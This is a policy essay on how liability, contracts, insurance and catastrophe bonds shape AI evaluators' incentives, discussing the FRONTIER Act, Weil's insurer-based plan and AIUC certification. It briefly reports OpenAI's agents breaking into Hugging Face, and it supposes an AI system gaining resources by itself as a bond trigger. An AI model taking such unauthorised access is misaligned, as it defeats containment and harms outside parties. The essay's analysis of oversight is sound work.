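| Is the verifier immune from lawsuits? | Almost entirely, for catastrophes | No | No | No |

### Whether auditors need a safe harbour

Brundage and colleagues favour targeted safe harbours for auditors. The argument for them is that an auditor with little capital may decline to audit the riskiest systems if one lawsuit could ruin it. But victims may have nobody to sue if the law protects the auditor and the audit protects the developer.

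There is little evidence yet that lawsuits deter AI evaluators from taking risky work. Evaluators have no special immunity today, and Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators tend to go where the danger seems greatest. That could change once someone sues an evaluator. Rating agencies refused at once in 2010, but they lost almost nothing by refusing, whereas an AI evaluator that refuses a developer gives up the fee and its access to the model.

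Legal costs may be a stronger argument for protection than damages. An evaluator that is sued has to pay lawyers even if it did nothing wrong, and a long case could use up most of a small organisation's money. A law could let courts dismiss weak claims early without protecting careless evaluators, but the FRONTIER Act's immunity goes much further.

The second concern, that nobody would be liable, applies mainly to California's 2025 draft. The FRONTIER Act leaves the developer liable, but the developer may not be able to pay. If a model caused $10 billion of damage and its developer had $2 billion, victims would be $8 billion short. An IVO with $5 million could cover less than 0.1% of the shortfall.

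Immunity for a small nonprofit would therefore cost these victims very little. But the FRONTIER Act would give the same protection to a large accounting firm that became an IVO and could pay hundreds of millions of dollars. A cap on damages that rose with the IVO's size would limit the risk for small organisations without excusing rich ones. Congress could also require insurance up to the cap, as the EU requires for its certifiers, and limit the protection to IVOs that kept their records and followed their approved plans.

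### What evaluators risk under their contracts

Evaluators already work inside AI companies, ahead of these laws. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

These terms partly match a policy framework that Anthropic published in June and that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. The framework recommends that evaluators protect confidential information but otherwise be generally free to publish, including criticism of the developer's conduct during the review. It also suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on the developers they assess.

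In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. OpenAI offers payment that doesn't depend on the findings, and some assessors decline it.

These arrangements put an evaluator's access, future work and any fee at risk. They give developers more control over an evaluator that reports too much than over one that misses something. An evaluator that leaks a trade secret can expect the developer to end its access and perhaps sue. If an evaluator overlooks a dangerous flaw, the developer may not know, or may be pleased with the favourable report.

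Redactions can also make mistakes harder to trace. If a published report omits the details of a test, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluator ran it badly. The FRONTIER Act would allow redactions in the public version too, but the government could demand the full report and the evidence behind it.

An agreed scope protects the evaluator from blame, but the developer may have imposed that scope, as Apollo complained OpenAI did in their pilot. Publishing the original scope and every later change would let readers see whether the evaluator or the developer had narrowed the work.

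A contract could also contain an indemnity, a promise by one side to pay if someone sues the other. If the developer indemnified the evaluator, a small evaluator could accept risky work without fearing bankruptcy. But it would have less to lose from a careless assessment, and it would depend on the developer for its legal defence as well as its access. If the evaluator indemnified the developer, it could owe far more than it owns, so only a very large or well-insured firm could safely sign.

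The developer and the evaluator could agree to a smaller penalty, such as repaying the fee if the evaluator skipped a test it had promised to run. But normally only the developer could enforce that promise, and a developer with a favourable report has little reason to. The contract would have to give the right to enforce it to someone who wants such failures found, such as a regulator, an insurer or a customer that relied on the report, and let that party inspect the evaluator's records.

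## Insurers in place of auditors

An insurer that has to pay for an AI developer's mistakes has its own reason to look for them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would therefore give insurers the job that the new American laws give to IVOs. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil likens IVOs to the credit rating agencies before 2008, because developers would choose and pay them and could shop for the most lenient. He argues that threatening to revoke licences wouldn't solve this, because a government that could tell careful verifiers from lax ones would have little need for private verifiers.

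### How Weil's plan would work

The law would require frontier developers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance but would give them no immunity. If a developer owed damages for harm it caused, its insurer would pay up to the policy limit.

The insurer would set the premium based on how much computing power the developer used for training, how its models did in capability and safety tests, and how widely it had deployed them. It would charge more when there was little evidence, so a developer could lower its premium by letting evaluators see more. Policies would run for a year, but a big change, such as training a new frontier model, would prompt a new assessment. The insurer could also require the developer to fix problems as a condition of cover.

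The insurer could employ its own specialists or hire an outside evaluator. An evaluator that worked for the insurer would not lose business by reporting a flaw, so L in the incentive model would fall to zero or below. It could still save money by doing shallow work, but the insurer would have reason to repeat some of the evaluator's tests. A small evaluator might then need to put little of its own money at risk.

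But developers would still choose their insurers and could shop for a low price. Weil responds that an insurer that charges too little will lose money on claims, but that can take a long time. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $200 million of insured harm, so that claims average $4 million a year. An insurer that puts the chance at 1% charges $2 million plus expenses and wins the client. It loses $2 million a year on average, but it has an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim. Until a claim comes, it looks more profitable than it is, and more careful insurers lose clients to it.

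Weil also says the government would need no AI expertise, because it would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. But a supervisor can't judge how much capital an insurer needs without estimating how likely AI claims are and whether many could arrive at once.

### Catastrophes too large to insure

Weil concedes that in an extreme catastrophe an insurer would have "no more at stake than a paid auditor", because the damage would far exceed what it could pay. Insurers are larger than evaluators, but they have the same judgment-proof problem.

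The policy limit has the same effect. Suppose a better evaluation would halve the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. That would prevent an average of $25 million of damage a year. An insurer with a $500 million limit would save only $250,000, so it would not pay $1 million for the evaluation.

Weil's first remedy is to make insurers disclose their risk assessments and to hold them liable for false ones. It is hard to prove that an estimate was false, because a disaster doesn't show that an insurer was wrong to call it a one-in-1,000 risk. It would be easier to prove that an insurer hid a test result. The penalty would also have to come before a disaster, since the insurer might have no money left to pay it afterwards.

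Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss. If a developer's carelessness did $10 million of damage but could easily have done far more, the developer would owe an extra sum that reflected the catastrophe it had risked, and it would pay while it still had money.

Weil suggests that if any frontier developer causes damage that no insurer could cover, every frontier developer should pay a share of it. Friedman (2025) likewise proposed collective liability so that AI companies would watch each other. The developer at fault would keep its full incentive to be careful if the shared payments began only after it had spent its own assets.

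The government could pay for losses above that. The American terrorism insurance programme, which Congress created after the September 2001 attacks, shares insurers' losses up to $100 billion a year. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes charging developers for such protection. The government would set each developer's fee by surveying experts on the risk, using a method that rewards honest and careful answers. People could judge whether the fee was sensible without waiting for a catastrophe, but they couldn't check it against real losses.

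Weil argues that insurers would still reduce the largest risks indirectly. Better containment and monitoring would have helped prevent OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the same precautions would help against much worse events. But insurers have no such reason to test for dangers that rarely cause ordinary claims, such as a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon.

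### Fire, boilers and reactors

Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which fire insurers founded in 1894 to test electrical equipment. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UL mark became a test of whether a product was insurable, and how building codes later came to require certified products. The paper is not an independent source, since its lead author works for an AI insurance company and Weil is a co-author, but the basic history is not in dispute. UL answered to the insurers that paid for fires but didn't pay for them itself, and an evaluator would be in much the same position under Weil's plan.

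Today manufacturers pay for UL's tests. Weil explains that the tests stay rigorous because people don't want to buy appliances that might hurt them, whereas an AI system can harm people who never bought it. Still, UL's later work suggests that a certifier can be useful without insurers' money behind it. In 1996, after relying on manufacturers' fees for decades, UL introduced a standard for circuit breakers that detect dangerous sparking, and the American electrical code required them from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failures fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though the breakers may explain only part of that fall.

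Boiler insurers, such as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, did their own inspections of the boilers they covered. An inspector could find a crack before it caused an explosion, and a repair cost little compared with the damage. Fires and boiler explosions were also common enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked, and boilers did not change much between inspections. States later passed boiler laws, so insurers were not solely responsible for making boilers safer.

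Nuclear power is a closer comparison to AI because the worst accident could ruin any insurer. Private insurers set up pools to cover American reactors, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 put government money behind that cover. Weil writes that the Act formed the pools, but they covered their first risk in March 1957, six months before Congress passed it.

Under the current system, as Trout and colleagues describe it, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident. The operators of all the reactors share about the next $13 billion, and the government takes responsibility for the rest. With around 100 reactors, the operators' share is about $130 million per reactor. Five AI developers would have to promise $2.6 billion each to raise the same amount.

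This arrangement made reactors insurable, but it can't show how much insurers improved safety, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses and inspects every plant. It also wouldn't be simple to copy. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report that Fathom sponsored, points out that a nuclear accident happens at one known site. A fault in a widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once, and someone would have to decide which losses the model had caused.

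### When insurers do little about safety

Insurance can make a developer less careful, as it can a certifier, so an insurer reduces harm only if its inspections, prices and conditions outweigh that effect. Trout (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025) accepts that insurers sometimes achieve this but also collects many failures. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz have documented insurers that underpriced policies to win customers, failed to cooperate on safety, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information.

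Cyber insurance is the most relevant failure. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025, according to CSIS, that insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. The insurers set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks. CSIS replies that cyber insurers had no good way to inspect their clients' systems and never pooled their data properly, and that AI insurers could do better with independent verification. Fathom promotes such verification, but the diagnosis is reasonable. It implies that buying insurance does not by itself produce good evaluations, because someone has to build the means of checking first.

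Trout, who now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, concludes that insurers could do the most good by covering large accidents that harm bystanders, because customers put little pressure on companies to prevent them. He doesn't expect that market to form by itself, so he favours a narrow legal requirement that would encourage AI developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Nuclear operators have one, and it pushes its members to follow good practice. An evaluator working for a mutual would still answer to the developers as a group, but no single developer could dismiss it.

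Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement with a "captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives. If a captive could hire the evaluator, the developer would again be choosing who evaluates it.

### Certificates and cover in 2026

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) already combines testing with insurance. Its AIUC-1 standard covers the security, safety and reliability of AI agents that businesses use. To be certified, a company must reach set scores in outside tests, repeated every quarter. CSIS reports that AIUC makes certification a condition of its insurance, which covers up to $50 million per customer. One customer, ElevenLabs, says its AI voice agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but the number of tests doesn't show how demanding they were.

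AIUC had raised $15 million when it launched (Fortune, 2025), which would not cover a $50 million claim. In Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, attributes the cover to "leading insurers". If those insurers bear the whole loss, AIUC mainly risks losing future business. The same was true of Sherlock's auditors when investors' deposits backed their work.

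Some rivals name the insurers behind them. According to Atrium, Testudo, an agent in the Lloyd's of London market, offers up to $9.25 million in coverage per customer, backed by Atrium, QBE and Apollo. Armilla offers up to $25 million, backed by Chaucer and Axis Capital. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a different kind of policy, which pays if an AI system misses a target agreed with the customer, such as an error rate. A missed target is easy to measure, but it concerns how well the product performs, not whether it is dangerous.

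These policies mostly cover businesses that build or use AI products. AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures in those models for now, because one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers. An insurer that excludes these losses has no financial reason to examine the model itself.

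Frontier developers have much less insurance than they might need. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. An executive at Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, said the industry did not yet have enough capacity for such companies. If Congress required $1 billion of cover now, developers might not be able to buy it.

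### Insurers write AI out of their policies

Most insurance against AI losses still comes from ordinary business policies that don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in such "silent" cover, which insurers haven't priced. Some people in the industry call warnings about this exposure overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

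Insurers are now removing that cover. Standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed for AI exclusions, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. Some insurers may never use their exclusions. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to do so.

The broadest wording would remove cover even where AI was not at fault. W. R. Berkley's proposed exclusion applies to claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an unfounded allegation might be enough to trigger it. The law firm Fenwick notes that other insurers narrow their cover less visibly, through definitions and questions on application forms.

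Instead of excluding AI from coverage, insurers could have asked their customers for better testing. A few do ask about AI safeguards, but an industry trainer quoted in Andrews's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* could not confirm that this was yet a standard part of deciding whom to cover. Excluding AI costs an insurer much less than learning to evaluate it. The rating agencies made a similar choice in 2010, when they refused to let issuers print the agencies' ratings.

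A legal requirement to carry insurance would make such refusals more serious. Weil says that if a developer has to change course because it can't afford the premium, the system is working. That is true if the premium reflects the danger. But insurers may also refuse cover because they can't estimate the risk, or because they have just lost money elsewhere. After the attacks of September 2001, they abruptly excluded terrorism. Some building projects stopped because their lenders required that cover, and the government had to step in. A government that made AI insurance compulsory could face similar pressure to provide the cover itself or suspend the rule.

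### Bonds that pay out after a catastrophe

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers won't by buying catastrophe bonds, which lose them money if a defined disaster happens. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and similar bonds were once proposed for audit firms. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by Daniel Reti and Weil, proposes a version for AI.

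A developer would set up a separate company to hold the investors' money in safe assets, and would pay the investors each year for taking the risk. If the disaster happened, the company would release the money to cover the damage. Otherwise, the investors would get it back at the end of the term.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would demand an annual return of 10% to 14% because nobody knows the true risk. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. That is comparable to the first layer of nuclear insurance, but tiny compared with the damage from the disasters that worry people most.

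The payments would also depend on an index of each developer's safety practices, which independent assessors would compile. If a poor score raised the rate from 10% to 14% on a $100 million bond, the developer would pay $4 million more a year. Avoiding that cost might justify some extra testing, though probably not a delayed release.

The index would again raise the question of who pays the examiner. Investors would want accurate scores because their money would be at risk, but many investors in mortgage securities before 2008 also had money at risk and still relied on ratings that the issuers had paid for. Trout and colleagues add that developers know far more about their models than outside investors do, so a bond can't replace proper evaluation.

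The bond's terms would also have to say who decides whether the disaster has happened. Reti and Weil describe three possibilities:

- A court awards damages above a set amount. This is likely to be accurate, but victims and investors might wait years.
- A measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources by itself. Payment could be quick, but the event might turn out to be harmless, or a real disaster might not fit the definition.
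- Total losses from AI across the industry pass a threshold. Nobody has to decide which developer was at fault, but someone has to decide which losses AI caused, and a careless developer bears less of the consequences.

They suggest combining the first two, so that a measured event would move the money into escrow and a court would later confirm who was liable. A scientific agency with no stake in the outcome can measure the earthquake for an earthquake bond, but much of the evidence for an AI bond would be in the developer's own logs. The developer would at least have some reason to produce them, because the bond would pay only if the event counted, whereas investors would want it not to count.

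An evaluator could hold some of the bond as its stake, much as Listokin and Taibleson wanted rating agencies to hold the debt they rated. But with a 2% chance of total loss each year, an evaluator holding $1 million of the bond would reduce its expected loss by only $10,000 a year if it halved the risk, so the stake would do little to make it more thorough.

### How an insurer's incentives differ from an auditor's

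An auditor usually has to approve or reject a model, but an insurer can charge more for a riskier one. If one model has a 0.5% yearly chance of causing $200 million of insured harm and another has a 1.5% chance, the fair premiums are $1 million and $3 million before expenses. An auditor might pass both, but the difference in premiums gives the developer of the riskier model a reason to adopt any safeguard that removes the extra risk for less than $2 million a year.

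An insurer can profit from covering a dangerous model if the premium is high enough, and the premium doesn't reflect harm above the policy limit or harm for which no court would hold the developer liable. An evaluator that reports only to the insurer may therefore spend its time on the risks that affect the premium.

An insurer can also protect itself after harm occurs by disputing the claim. The drug company Merck lost roughly $1.4 billion in a 2017 cyberattack. Its insurers argued that their exclusion for acts of war applied, and they did not settle until January 2024. An AI insurer could argue that a model's supplier caused the loss, or that the developer had let its certification lapse. Trout and colleagues think audits are useful partly because they can give insurers grounds to refuse claims. As with certifiers' insurance, such refusals can leave victims unpaid.

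Liability insurers also commonly pay for the policyholder's legal defence. When a victim sues, the insurer and the developer both benefit if the court finds the developer did nothing wrong. An evaluation that warned of the flaw that caused the harm could cost the insurer money, so the insurer has a reason to keep that evaluation out of court, or to ask for future warnings by telephone instead of in writing. An auditor with its own money at risk has a similar reason to hide a flaw it missed, but the insurer may want to hide one its evaluator found.

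Even without a lawsuit, an insurer may keep its findings private because they help it set better prices than its competitors. Malpractice insurers did share their records with the Closed Claims Project, whose researchers used them to find ways to make anaesthesia safer. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to cut deaths sharply. Weil's disclosure rule could make AI insurers share their assessments too, but other evaluators would learn little from a published premium or a one-page summary. A law could instead require the evaluator to send its full report to the regulator and the insurer at the same time, much as the FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to report to the department and the developer together.
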